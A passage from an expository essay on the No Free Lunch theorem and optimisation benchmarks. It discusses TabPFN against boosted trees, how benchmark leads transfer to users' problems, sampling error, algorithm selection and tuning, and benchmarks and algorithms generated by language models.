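Wolpert is right about the logic, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics cannot prove facts about the distribution of real datasets. But a preference for simplicity is a single assumption that can be used in many applications, and the theorem gives no reason to think that hospitals, banks and factories each need a different assumption. Experiments would have to show whether a single learner can serve all of them well.

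### Tables as a practical test

Tables of data are a good place to look because they come from many fields and their columns can mean anything. Gradient-boosted trees have been the standard method for decades. The method builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions. A decision tree splits the rows according to whether the value in some column is above a threshold. The split depends only on the order of the values, so a few extreme values do little harm.

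TabPFN, a neural network from the company Prior Labs, has a very different bias. It learns in advance from millions of artificial tables. For a new problem, it reads the labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and makes its predictions without further training. These predictions approximate those given by Bayes' rule if the real table came from the same source as the artificial ones. The program that generates the artificial tables therefore defines an explicit problem distribution, which is rare in this subject.

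Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on the newest version, describes the generator. For each table, the generator draws a random network of variables linked by cause and effect, with no loops. It fills in the variables that have no causes, then computes the rest from their causes using randomly chosen functions and added noise. It then selects some variables as columns and one as the label to predict. The prior thus favours labels that arise from the other columns, or share causes with them, through a limited number of steps.

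The developers also add kinds of structure they expect in real tables, such as dependence on location or time. The previous version did badly on rapidly oscillating functions, so they changed the generator to produce more suitable functions. TabPFN-3 did not learn from real tables, but its prior contains a good deal of human knowledge about them.

In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,030 datasets and compared methods with their standard settings. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for the second version of TabPFN, boosted trees scored best on 31.6%, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. This count favours the first two groups because each included several models, while TabPFN was a single model. TabPFN had the best average rank of the individual models.

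Jiang and colleagues write that the lack of a dominant winner underscores the No Free Lunch theorem. But under the uniform average, all of these methods would also tie with guessing, and no property of a training table would help predict which method will do best on it. Jiang and colleagues found several properties that do help. Boosted trees tended to win on tables with more skewed columns. The tables on which conventional networks won averaged about 8,300 rows, and 57% of their columns contained categories instead of quantities. Those on which TabPFN won averaged about 2,800 rows.

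The newer version, TabPFN-3, has a clearer lead. Prior Labs report that it wins more than 80% of comparisons with tuned boosted trees on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and more than 93% in a mode that uses extra computation on each problem. On a set of 13 larger datasets with up to a million training rows, it also beats trees tuned for eight hours.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds TabPFN-3 ahead of CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers will default, and on six of seven for predicting how much lenders will lose. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averages 0.854 over 49 datasets, and XGBoost averages 0.828. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that tabular foundation models now often beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized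 datasets.

These results support Goldblum and colleagues, because they show that tables from very different fields share enough structure for one prior, learned entirely from artificial data, to do well on most of them. The results also fit Wolpert's account, in which TabPFN-3 succeeds because its prior is aligned with the tables people collect.

The alignment is weaker for some medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets, and each method leads on four. TabPFN-3's leads are no larger than the reported spread of the scores. XGBoost's leads all exceed that spread, though two are only about 0.001 and 0.002. Its other two leads are the largest gaps in the comparison, and both are on intensive-care records. XGBoost scores 0.819 against TabPFN-3's 0.792 on MIMIC, and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU. Perhaps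 the artificial tables lack some structure that intensive-care records have, but the comparison does not identify the cause.

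## What a benchmark score says about problems outside the benchmark

TabPFN-3 leads on most of the datasets in the TabArena benchmark, but XGBoost predicts better from intensive-care records, so a hospital that relied on the TabArena ranking would pick the weaker method for those records. Rankings of search algorithms can mislead in the same way. How far a user can trust a ranking depends on how closely the benchmark problems resemble the user's own.

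### How similar the problems have to be

Suppose a mill publishes a benchmark of 24 flours, 18 white and six wholemeal, for comparing ways to find the best oven setting. Each strategy gets a score between 0 and 1 on each flour. Strategy A scores 0.9 on every white flour and 0.4 on every wholemeal one, while strategy B scores 0.7 on all 24. A therefore wins on the benchmark, with an average of 0.775. But a baker who uses white and wholemeal flours equally often would average 0.65 with A, and would do better with B.

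We can treat the suite as one problem distribution, Q(f), and the problems that the user will meet as another, P(f). The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ_f |P(f) − Q(f)|.

This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problem in common. If we count all flours of one kind as the same problem, the distance between the mill's benchmark and the baker's flours is 0.25.

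Let g(f) be A's score on f minus B's. A's average lead on the suite exceeds its average lead on the user's problems by

Σ_f (Q(f) − P(f)) g(f).

Some problems are more common in the suite than in the user's work, and their extra probability adds up to d. The problems that are more common in the user's work also have a total of d in extra probability. The worst case for A is that it has its largest lead on all the former and its largest deficit on all the latter. Its lead therefore falls by at most

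d × (max g − min g).

For the flours, this is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.125, which is the change from a lead of 0.075 to a deficit of 0.05.

When scores lie between 0 and 1, g lies between −1 and 1, so the lead can fall by at most 2d. If A leads by more than 2d on the suite, it must also lead on the user's problems. A lead of 0.10 therefore carries over if the distance d is below 0.05. Without further information, this limit cannot be relaxed. If A wins by a full point on 55% of the suite and loses by a full point on 45%, its lead is 0.10, and moving 5% of the probability from the problems it wins to those it loses produces a tie. But if the two algorithms never differ by more than 0.2 on any problem, a lead of 0.10 carries over at any distance below 0.25.

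The bound is hard to apply because users rarely know the distance. Taken literally, the distance is usually 1, since nobody's scheduling problem exactly matches a function in the suite. The bound becomes useful only if we group problems into kinds, so that each algorithm performs about equally well on all problems of the same kind, and estimate how common each kind is. Kononova and colleagues think benchmark problems and industrial problems are unlikely to come from the same distribution, although people who choose an algorithm by its benchmark results implicitly assume that they do.

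### Sampling error and the choice of a winner

The bound takes A's average lead over Q as known, but a suite is at best a sample from Q. If it consists of n independent random draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed lead exceeds the true one by t or more to

exp(−n t²/2).

With 24 problems, t has to be 0.50 before this limit falls to 5%. Bringing t down to 0.05 takes about 2,400 problems.

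These figures allow for leads that vary between −1 and 1 from one problem to the next. If the lead has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the standard error over 24 problems is about 0.04, and the observed lead exceeds the true one by more than 0.07 about one time in 20. An observed lead of 0.10 then leaves 0.03 to cover the difference between the suite and the user's problems, so the distance between the two has to be below 0.015.

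Running each of the 24 functions in 15 versions gives 360 problems, but they are not independent. Kononova and colleagues note that an algorithm's performance should be stable across versions of the same function. The extra runs therefore make the algorithm's score on that function more precise but add little information about other functions.

The designers of BBOB also chose its functions to isolate particular difficulties, rather than drawing them at random. Researchers nevertheless tend to publish results as a flat list with one row per function. Kononova and colleagues object that such a list makes all the functions look equally informative and safe to average, although an average over functions chosen this way is "rather meaningless".

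When two strategies have similar scores, the mix of problems in the benchmark can decide which one leads. If the mill's benchmark had 15 white flours and nine wholemeal ones, strategy A would lead by 0.0125, but with 14 white and ten wholemeal, strategy B would lead by about 0.008.

Opara and Arabas point out that using a ready-made suite saves work, protects researchers from methodological mistakes and lets them compare a new algorithm with older ones without repeating the old experiments. But the more algorithms people try on the same problems, the more likely it is that the best result is partly luck. Suppose that 100 algorithms are equally good on Q, and that each one's score varies independently from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a suite of 24 problems, the highest of the 100 averages will be about 0.10 above the true value. Reporting the best of 100 parameter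 settings inflates the score in the same way.

### The two professors

Without an assumption that connects the benchmark suite to new problems, even a long record of wins may have no predictive value. Wolpert illustrates this with two professors, Smith and Jones, who each produce a search algorithm for any objective function they are given. The past functions form a training set, each labeled with the professor whose algorithm did better on it. The task is to predict whose algorithm will do better on a function outside the set.

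One rule predicts that the professor with more wins so far will win again, and another predicts that the other professor will win. Suppose Smith has won on nine functions out of ten, and three new functions are coming. There are eight possible sequences of winners, from three wins for Smith to three for Jones. If all eight are equally likely, each rule makes an average of 1.5 correct predictions, just like the learners that predicted the three untried kinds of loaf. Wolpert adds that this is true even if Jones always submits random search.

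The average here covers every possible pattern of wins, which assumes more ignorance than a uniform distribution over objective functions does. Wolpert includes the case in which each professor always submits the same algorithm. But if we know both algorithms, we can calculate which does better on any given function, so only one pattern of wins is possible. In the earlier three-point example, the adaptive rule beats the fixed order on three functions and loses on two. If all eight functions are equally likely, it's reasonable to bet that the adaptive rule will win more often than it loses, even though their average performance is the same.

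If functions are drawn uniformly at random, a past lead is no evidence about the expected lead on a new draw. This is consistent with the transfer bound. For the oven with a hundred settings, a suite of 24 functions is at a distance of almost exactly 1 from the uniform distribution over all 3^100 functions, so the bound does not guarantee that any lead will transfer.

Winning on a suite proves an algorithm worse elsewhere, as Strauss and Balasubramanian complain, but this seems less serious given how small the average loss is. If an algorithm leads by an average of 0.10 on the 24 functions, its total lead is 2.4. It must lose the same total on the other functions, an average of about 5 × 10^-48 per function. The lead on the suite is therefore no evidence of a noticeable disadvantage on the user's problems, and it is evidence of an advantage only if those problems resemble the ones in the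 suite.

### Random search as a yardstick

One can ask whether a score is good on the test problem before asking whether it carries over to new ones. If a fraction q of all points misses some target, the chance that m random evaluations all miss it is close to q^m, as described earlier.

Wolpert and Macready prove that, for a fixed function, the same number is also the fraction of all search algorithms that would miss the target within m evaluations, so it can be used to test how well an algorithm did. If an algorithm has made 100 evaluations and 1% of all points are at least as good as the best it found, then about 63% of all possible algorithms would have done at least as well, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. Wolpert and Macready call it "hardly a stirring endorsement" when an algorithm does worse than half of all algorithms.

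The test requires knowing how common good values are. On a test function with known values, one can count the good ones. For other functions, Wolpert and Macready suggest approximating the values with a normal distribution, since the values of many functions roughly follow one. Suppose that an algorithm finds a value three standard deviations better than the average in 1,000 evaluations. Under a normal distribution, about 0.135% of points are that good, so random search also has a 74% chance of finding one in 1,000 evaluations.

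They also propose comparing the algorithm with random search throughout a run. If a share z of the points is better than the best value so far, random search needs about 1/z further evaluations to find an improvement. When only one point in 10,000 is better, an algorithm that finds an improvement after 50 evaluations is about 200 times as fast. Plotting these comparisons shows at which stages the algorithm does better or worse than random search, and repeating the run from different starting points gives error bars.

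Beating random search on a few functions shows only that an algorithm does better on those functions. Wolpert and Macready warn readers to be very wary of generalising from a comparison that tests one parameter setting on a few sample problems. An algorithm may even beat random search for a reason unrelated to searching, such as a lucky guess about where the best point lies.

### Moving the optimum without destroying the structure

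Many simple test functions have their best point at the centre of the search space. The sphere function, for example, is the sum of the squares of the variables, so its minimum is where they are all 0. Suppose there are ten variables, each between −5 and 5, and an algorithm halves all ten at every step, whatever scores it receives. After 13 steps every variable is within 0.001 of the optimum, a result that would beat many serious optimisers. If we move the minimum to the point where every variable is 1, the algorithm still converges to the centre, where the value is now 10 instead of 0.

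Wolpert and Macready mention a remedy in a footnote, which is to consider only problem distributions that stay the same under some relabellings of the points, so that no algorithm is sure to find the best point with its first evaluation. BBOB applies this idea by shifting and rotating its problem instances. The rotations also stop an algorithm from benefiting from structure that happens to line up with the axes. For example, an algorithm that adjusts one variable at a time does well on an ellipsoid stretched along the axes but often does poorly after a rotation, because changing one variable then affects the best values of the others.

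For strings of three bits, there are eight ways to choose which bits to flip and six ways to reorder the positions. The resulting 8 × 6 = 48 relabellings keep every pair of neighbouring strings neighbours. The eight strings have 8! = 40,320 permutations in all, and each of the other 40,272 separates at least one pair of neighbours.

If we apply the 48 relabellings to a function with a single best point, that point lands on each string exactly six times, so every first guess has the same 1 in 8 chance of success. A hill climber can still benefit if similar strings have similar values. If we used all 40,320 permutations instead, we would get the function's whole base class, on which every algorithm performs the same as random search on average. For ten bits, about 3.7 billion relabellings keep the structure, while the total number of permutations has 2,640 digits.

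Rowe and Vose (2011), in *Unbiased Black Box Search Algorithms*, explain that relabelling an algorithm by permuting the points leaves its average score over a class of problems unchanged if the permutation turns every problem in the class into another problem in the class. Running the algorithm on relabelled points gives the same traces as running it unchanged on relabelled problems, and the relabelled problems are the same class in a different order. The result holds for every performance measure, even if the class is not closed under all permutations. Rowe and Vose credit the theorems behind it to Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán.

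They add that one can choose a relabelling at random before each run. This keeps the algorithm's average over the class the same, and its expected score on its worst problem is at least as good as the original's. For example, the three-bit hill climber that always starts at 000 needs four evaluations on half of the OneMax functions and an average of 3.125 over all of them. If it starts at a random string, it needs 3.125 on average for every function. On a class that is closed under permutation, choosing at random among all permutations turns any algorithm into random search, so no algorithm can have a better worst case than random search on such a class.

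*No Free Lunch and Benchmarks* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Vose, 2013) extends the theory to benchmarks that need not be closed under permutation, and to comparisons restricted to certain algorithms, a limited number of steps or a given performance measure. Such results can show, before anyone runs two algorithms, that they must tie on a benchmark. Users still need an assumption about how the benchmark relates to their own problems.

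Which relabellings preserve a class of problems depends on the class. Rowe and Vose give the example of choosing a non-empty subset of integers whose sum is as close as possible to zero. With three integers, the string 000 stands for the empty set, which is given an infinite value because it isn't allowed. Flipping bits would move that value to another string, so among relabellings that flip bits or reorder positions, only the six reorderings preserve the class.

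Another example is the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Some evolutionary algorithms represent candidate solutions as strings and combine two by cutting both at the same place and joining the first part of one to the second part of the other. How well this works depends on the order in which the strings list the points. An algorithm could do well on a benchmark whose networks all list their points in a helpful order, but lose this advantage on a user's network that doesn't. Rerunning the benchmark with the points shuffled would reveal this dependence.

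Such transformations can also make a suite less realistic. In an engineering problem, one variable may be a thickness and another a temperature, and each may affect the result largely independently of the other. A rotation mixes them and penalises algorithms that treat variables separately, even though that might be the right approach for the engineer. Randomising a function's position and direction is fair if the user knows nothing about either.

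### The evaluation budget

The ranking of two algorithms on the same functions can also reverse when the budget changes. *Empirical Evaluation of an Elitist Replacement Strategy for Differential Evolution with Micro-Populations* (2025) compares two versions of differential evolution, one with a standard population and one with a very small population. Differential evolution makes a new point by adding a multiple of the difference between two members of its population to a third member.

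With 1,000 evaluations, the same version was significantly better on all of the first ten test functions. With 100,000 evaluations, it was significantly better on only three, the other version was significantly better on five, and the remaining two showed no significant difference. Increasing the budget would thus have changed a study's finding from a clear win for one version to mixed results that slightly favoured the other.

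Population size is a likely reason for such reversals. With a thousand evaluations, a population of 50 runs for about 20 generations and a population of five for about 200. More generations usually mean faster progress at the start, while a larger population keeps more variety for later. The leading algorithm also changed early in García-Martínez and colleagues' tests against random search.

The position of the optimum mattered too. On the fourth function, with 1,000 evaluations, shifting the function reversed the result, and both the original difference and the reversed one were statistically significant. (This need not mean that either version favours the centre, since a shift also changes which part of the function lies inside the search space.)

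A user should therefore look for results at the number of evaluations they can run. An engineer who can run 300 simulations learns little from a ranking at 100,000 evaluations, even if the test functions closely resemble their problem. In the transfer bound, the lead must be on the performance measure that the user cares about.

### Recombining test functions

Sroka wanted to show that the way people build a benchmark can create differences between algorithms that tie on the original problems. Sroka started with the enumeration described earlier, in which 24 fixed search orders tied over all 16 functions from four points to {0, 1}.

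Sroka then removed the two constant functions and built two new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the remaining functions point by point. Efficiency is 1 if the first evaluation finds a 0, and 0 if the search needs all four evaluations. Average efficiency was about 0.33 lower on each new benchmark than on the original, a highly significant difference. The two new benchmarks barely differed from each other. Sroka concludes that algebraic changes to the functions can lead to local violations of the theorem.

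This conclusion does not follow from the numbers. Subtracting 0100 from 1100 gives 1000, which was already among the original functions, and most of the listed sums and differences likewise reproduce the function they replace. A search takes the same number of evaluations on a given function no matter how the function was derived.

The shift in efficiency seems to come from mistakenly adding and subtracting evaluation counts instead of searching new problems. In one example, the sum of 0010 and 1001 is 1011, but Sroka reports that the order 1, 3, 4, 2 solves the sum in three evaluations and 1011 in four. Four is correct, because the only 0 in 1011 is at point 2, which this order visits last. Three is the total of the order's counts on the two parts, one for 0010 and two for 1001.

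The statistical test would not show a change in ranking, because it compares average efficiency between benchmarks over all 24 orders together. A harder benchmark can lower every algorithm's score equally and leave them tied.

In another experiment, Sroka sampled functions at problem sizes from 10 to 100 and allowed four evaluations on each. The largest size had only three functions and three orders, and on one of these functions the orders differed by up to 19.4%. We would expect such differences when a few orders evaluate different points of a few functions. They do not conflict with a theorem about the average over a closed set, and we can't tell from such a small sample which order would do better on other functions.

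Removing a function from a benchmark or giving it more weight can break a tie between algorithms, as in the three-point example with unequal probabilities. This general point about benchmark design does not depend on the experiment. To show that a particular way of building benchmarks favours some algorithms, one would have to run the algorithms on functions that actually differ.

### Problems from industry

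Building a benchmark suite from real problems is the obvious way to make it more like the problems users face. Kononova and colleagues propose a shared collection of benchmarks based on industrial problems, with descriptions that practitioners can understand and a database of results that the research community maintains. A user would look for the test problems most similar to their own and choose the algorithm that did best on those. This is more sensible than relying on an overall ranking, because it tries to match the test problems to the user's.

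Few real-world test problems are available. Kononova and colleagues report that only 15 of the 63 entries in a repository of test problems, suites and generators were based on real-world problems. Most existing collections come from a single branch of engineering, such as the design of trusses or pressure vessels, and their problems often have a fixed number of variables. A collection from car design may be no more similar to a chemist's problems than BBOB is.

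It is also hard to tell which problems are similar. Kononova and colleagues cite a poll in which practitioners submitted 45 problems. For roughly 80%, many important features were unknown, such as whether the function was continuous. The range of the objective values was unknown for 40%, which makes it hard even to put scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For 20%, nobody knew any solution that satisfied all the constraints.

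Computing time is another obstacle. Testing ten algorithms on a suite of 20 industrial simulations, with 15 runs of 300 evaluations for each algorithm on each simulation, would take 900,000 evaluations. If each evaluation takes an hour, one computer would need more than a century.

Some projects replace the simulation with problems that take less computation. Kononova and colleagues describe one that generates artificial functions with the characteristics of several vehicle dynamics problems, and another, called Ealain, that produces many versions of a camera optimisation problem. These generators reduce the sampling error because they can supply as many problems as a study needs. But the generated problems may leave out the feature that determines which algorithm performs best, so researchers should check the ranking on at least a few of the original simulations.

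The proposal seems right for a company that repeatedly solves the same kind of problem, such as designing new car bodies. Its past problems are probably a better sample of its future ones than any public benchmark suite. For someone with a single unfamiliar problem, a collection of industrial benchmarks helps only if it contains a similar problem. Artificial functions are also still useful, because researchers can change one property at a time and see its effect, which is rarely possible with a simulation.

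### Benchmarks written by language models

Ono, Harada and Miura (2026), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, generate test problems without collecting data from industry. Their system prompts Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model, for a five-variable formula on which one named algorithm outperforms another. It tests each formula, keeps the best ones and gives some of them to the model as examples for the next generation. Each run produces 20 generations of ten formulas.

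The two algorithms were a genetic algorithm and differential evolution. For every formula, Ono and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times and ranked the 40 results together. They counted a search as successful if it found a formula where all 20 of the chosen algorithm's results were better than all 20 of the other algorithm's, and the chosen algorithm's best values were not negative. The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten for their system and three alternatives, each allowed to test the same number of formulas or problems.

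| Method of generating problems | Genetic algorithm wins | Differential evolution wins |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that sees earlier formulas | 8 | 9 |
| Language model that sees only one fixed example | 3 | 10 |
| Random changes to formulas, without a language model | 0 | 10 |
| Adjusting a landscape made of 30 peaks | 4 | 0 |

Formulas that favour differential evolution were easy to find, even without feedback from earlier attempts. Formulas that favour the genetic algorithm were rarer, and the language model found them more often when it could build on earlier formulas. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with random changes is a little unfair, because that method normally gets far more attempts.

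An algorithm can rank first in every comparison even when the difference is tiny. In one of the eight successful searches for the genetic algorithm, the best values of the two algorithms were both 0.270 to three digits. In another, they were 0.0007 and 0.134. Both wins count equally in the ranking, though a user might not care about the first. The results also hold only for the parameter settings used in the experiment.

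Ono and colleagues' experiment goes further than Oltean's, which reversed rankings mainly with large tables of values. They obtained both rankings with formulas that fit on one line. Many of the formulas also resemble existing BBOB functions on numerical measures of shape, especially functions that are much steeper in some directions than in others. A preference for simple or structured problems is therefore not enough to decide between these two algorithms, which supports Wolpert's view that such a choice requires a more specific assumption.

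The same technique could produce a misleading benchmark. A developer could generate hundreds of reasonable-looking formulas, keep those on which a new algorithm wins, and publish them as a test suite. Every score would be correct, but the suite would sample only problems that the algorithm wins on. Readers can guard against this by giving more weight to results on problems that someone chose before seeing how the algorithms performed.

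Ono and colleagues intend a different use, helping developers find an algorithm's weaknesses. Their analysis suggests, for instance, that the problems favouring the genetic algorithm are highly sensitive to how the variables are scaled. A developer of differential evolution could test whether rescaling the variables removes its disadvantage on these problems. The developer would still need a sample of users' problems to estimate how often users would benefit from this change.

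## Choosing an algorithm for the problems at hand

Suppose an architect wants to shape a concrete roof so that it sags as little as possible under its own weight. The heights of 85 control points determine the shape, and a computer takes about 0.4 seconds to analyse each candidate shape. The architect is willing to wait 15 minutes, long enough for about 2,400 analyses, and must choose an optimiser. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) compares 16 optimisers on this problem. Among those that used the full 15 minutes, the median sag ranged from 0.70 to 2.79 cm.

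The equal average performance of all optimisers over all functions does not help the architect choose one, because the architect knows that the heights are continuous, that a tiny change in one of them barely affects the sag, and that the control points act together. To find out which optimiser does best on such functions, the architect needs either an analysis of them or test results on similar ones.

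### Rice's algorithm selection problem

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) gave this decision a general form. The user measures some features of each problem to solve, called an instance, predicts from them how well each candidate algorithm would do, and runs the one with the best predicted performance. The prediction rule comes from the results of running all the candidates on earlier instances.

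A research network's web page, COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, gives a formal definition. There is a set of instances with a probability distribution D over them, a set of algorithms, and a performance measure m. The task is to find a rule s, which assigns an algorithm s(i) to each instance i, that gives the best value of

E_{i∼D} m(i, s(i)),

the average performance over instances drawn from D.

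Researchers compare a selector with two reference points. The first is the single best algorithm, which has the best average performance when used on every instance. A selector is worth having only if it beats this algorithm. The second is the ideal per-instance choice, which uses whichever algorithm is best on each instance and which nobody can know in advance.

For example, suppose the baker can search the oven's hundred settings for the best one in either small or large steps. Experience with earlier flours suggests that small steps are faster when a flour has less than 5% bran. The table gives the number of bakes needed for six new flours.

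| Flour | Bran | Small steps | Large steps | Ideal choice | Bran rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2% | 11 | 26 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 4% | 30 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 9% | 37 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 10% | 41 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 12% | 34 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Average | | 27 | 20 | 15 | 17 |

The single best algorithm takes large steps and needs 20 bakes on average, five more than the ideal choice. The bran rule picks the wrong strategy for the third flour but still averages 17 bakes, so it closes 60% of that five-bake gap.

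The bran content is printed on the bag, so the baker doesn't need to bake any test loaves to measure it. If measuring it took two test loaves, the average would rise to 19 and the rule would close only 20% of the gap. If it took four, the average would be 21, and the baker would do better to take large steps every time.

### Measured gains

In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest between programs for the satisfiability problem, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the 300 instances. Choosing the best solver for each instance would have solved 92%. A solver can read the conditions in an instance, so many features that could help make this choice, such as the number of conditions per variable, take almost no time to compute.

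In black-box search, features usually have to be computed from evaluations. Exploratory landscape analysis, a common approach, evaluates a sample of points and computes statistics such as how well a simple curve fits the values. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) measured how useful such features are on the 24 BBOB functions with ten variables. They trained a selector on 100 versions of each function and tested it on ten others. It used 500 evaluations to compute the features and 10,000 to run one of six optimisers.

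The best single algorithm of the six was a version of CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that uses successful points to learn which directions to explore. It also received 10,500 evaluations. The selector beat it in 70% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win; 50% would mean no gain.

However, the test functions were shifted or rotated copies of the training functions. Kononova and colleagues warn that such tests may be too easy, because a couple of features can be enough for almost perfect selection. A selector can do well by identifying which of the 24 functions it has been given and choosing the optimiser that performed best on it in training.

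Tanaka and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they stretched the test functions' values without changing their order. The baker could do the same by cubing every loaf's score. Some optimisers, including CMA-ES, use only the order of the values, so they make the same moves after the stretch. A model that predicts which of two such optimisers will win should therefore make the same predictions as before.

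Instead, the predictor got much worse after the stretch, explaining only 23% of the variation in how often one optimiser beat the other, down from 85%. A predictor that used only features unaffected by stretching explained 45% both times. The first predictor had evidently relied on details of the scale that happened to distinguish the training functions but had no effect on the two optimisers. Computing the features from the ranks of the values removed this dependence, and the resulting predictor explained 66% both before and after.

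The full selector's success rate against the single best algorithm fell from 70% to about 60% on the stretched functions. Part of this drop came from the optimisers themselves, because some of the six use the sizes of the values and so performed differently on the stretched functions. Adding stretched functions to the training set raised the rate to 64 or 65%.

No version worked on functions that were entirely absent from the training data. When Tanaka and colleagues left a function out, the predictions for it were typically worse than always predicting the average.

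### From one suite to another

*On the Structural (Dis)Agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization* (2026) notes that most studies of algorithm selection rely almost exclusively on BBOB. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) tested whether selectors carry over to other suites, including practical problems. They used BBOB, a second artificial suite called CEC, a set of robot movement problems and a set of drone route-planning problems. They trained selectors for eight optimisers on each suite in turn and tested them on all four.

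The baseline always used the optimiser with the best average on the training suite. With six variables, the selectors mostly failed to beat it on a new suite. The main exception was a selector trained on CEC and tested on the drone problems. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the worst optimiser and 1 always choosing the best, it scored up to 0.8 higher than the baseline. Rescaling the values before computing the features is a standard recommendation, but it shrank this lead to between 0.1 and 0.4. With more variables, selectors beat the baseline in a few more cases, but most of the gains were modest.

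One reason for the failures is that a single optimiser dominated some of the suites. With six variables, the selectors trained on BBOB chose the same optimiser 90% of the time and those trained on the drone problems 96% of the time, so both had learned little more than the baseline.

The problems in different suites also tend to have different features. Cenikj and colleagues paired problems with similar features and counted the pairs that joined two different suites. For problems with 30 variables, BBOB and CEC had up to 69% of the largest possible number of such pairs. Most combinations of suites that included the robot or drone problems were close to zero.

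Even within the robot problems, the best optimiser changed with the size of the task. One optimiser led by a wide margin with six variables and 20,000 evaluations, another led with 12 variables and 10,000 evaluations, and a third led with 18 or more variables and fewer than 10,000 evaluations. A user who knows only that an optimiser is good for robot problems could easily pick the wrong one.

Selectors trained on a mixture of all four suites did beat the baseline, but the test problems came from those same suites. A robot test problem, for example, differed from some training problems only in the positions the robot had to reach.

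### Why the theorem still applies to a selector

A selector and its candidates together form one search algorithm, which evaluates some points, computes features from their values and uses those features to decide how to continue. So if it never evaluates the same point twice, it performs the same as random search when averaged uniformly over all possible objective functions. Under that average, no feature computed from the sample can predict which candidate will do better.

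Selection works only if the same algorithm tends to do best on instances with similar features and the new instances resemble the old ones. The formal definition includes the second assumption, because all the instances come from a single distribution D. If the new instances come from a different distribution, the transfer bound applies to the selector's lead over the single best algorithm, as it does to any other lead on a benchmark.

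### Searching for a heuristic

Instead of choosing an algorithm from a fixed list, one can search for a new one. A hyper-heuristic searches a space of heuristics, rating each by its score on some training problems. Poli and Graff proved in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists* that some hyper-heuristics are better than others in some practical situations.

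McDermott summarises their argument as follows. Testing a heuristic takes time, so the set of training problems has to be small. The set is then too small to produce every possible rearrangement of scores among the heuristics. The higher-level problem is therefore not closed under permutation, and the sharpened theorem does not apply.

We can see this in the three-point example, which has twelve deterministic algorithms, four for each starting point. Let an algorithm score 1 if its first evaluation finds a 1, and 0 otherwise. On the function 001, the four algorithms that start at point 3 score 1 and the other eight score 0. There are 495 ways to distribute four 1s among twelve algorithms, but the functions with a single 1 produce only three of these distributions. If an algorithm that starts at point 1 scores 0, the next one tried should therefore start at a different point.

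This example includes all eight functions, so the advantage exists even when the twelve algorithms tie on average. But the advantage is only in finding an algorithm that does well on the function used for testing. If the next function is equally likely to be any of the eight, the chosen algorithm has no advantage on it. Poli and Graff's result is therefore a reason to expect some hyper-heuristics to search better than others, but it does not show whether the heuristics they find will work on new problems.

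*Free lunches for function and program induction* (Poli, Graff Guerrero and McPhee, 2009) gives a similar result for methods that search for functions or programs, such as formulas that fit a set of data points.

### Tuning

Under the theorem, an algorithm with different parameter settings counts as a different algorithm. Tuning is therefore another way of choosing an algorithm, usually one for a whole class of problems. In the 1980s, researchers in evolutionary computation were already using one genetic algorithm to tune another. Current tuning programs include SMAC and irace.

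The bound for empirical risk minimisation, with settings in place of rules, can be used to estimate how many problems tuning requires. A company tries k settings on n independently drawn problems, scored from 0 to 1, and keeps the setting with the best average. On a new problem from the same source, that setting's expected score is at most √(ln k / (2n)) below that of the best of the k. With five settings and 200 problems, the bound is 0.063. With 1,000 settings it is 0.13, and the company would need about 860 problems to bring it back to 0.063. A company with only a few past problems should therefore compare only a few settings, unless it has other reasons to trust the result.

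Knowing how an algorithm works can replace some of this testing. L-SHADE is a version of differential evolution whose population shrinks steadily during a run, and it did well in competitions with budgets of 10,000 evaluations or more. With only 1,200 evaluations and a starting population of 20 points, it loses a quarter of them in the first 300 evaluations, before it has explored much. Ambrosini changed the schedule so that the population stays at 20 for about three quarters of a short run. Across three L-SHADE variants and 17 problems, this improved the results in 40 of 51 comparisons and never made them significantly worse.

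The same idea failed for Harris hawks optimisation, which moves from wide exploration to closer search during a run. Making it explore for longer in short runs worsened results on ten of the 17 problems and improved them on none. The extra exploration leaves too little time for the closer search, whereas L-SHADE's points can keep improving while its shrinkage is delayed and more of them are kept.

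### Algorithms written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write whole search algorithms. In systems such as FunSearch and LLaMEA, the model writes a program, and the system scores it on a set of problems and gives the best programs back to the model to build on. One version of LLaMEA uses a separate program to tune the numerical parameters, so the model is used mainly to design the algorithm's structure.

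*From Performance to Understanding* argues for aiming this process at named classes of problems. A class as broad as all continuous functions offers little guidance on how to design an algorithm. The paper proposes a loop with four steps:

1. A language model writes and refines algorithms on problems inspired by real applications.
2. Researchers work out which components and settings account for the results.
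3. They use features to group the problems into classes on which the same components help.
4. They turn these findings into design rules for each class and add the rules to the model's next prompts.

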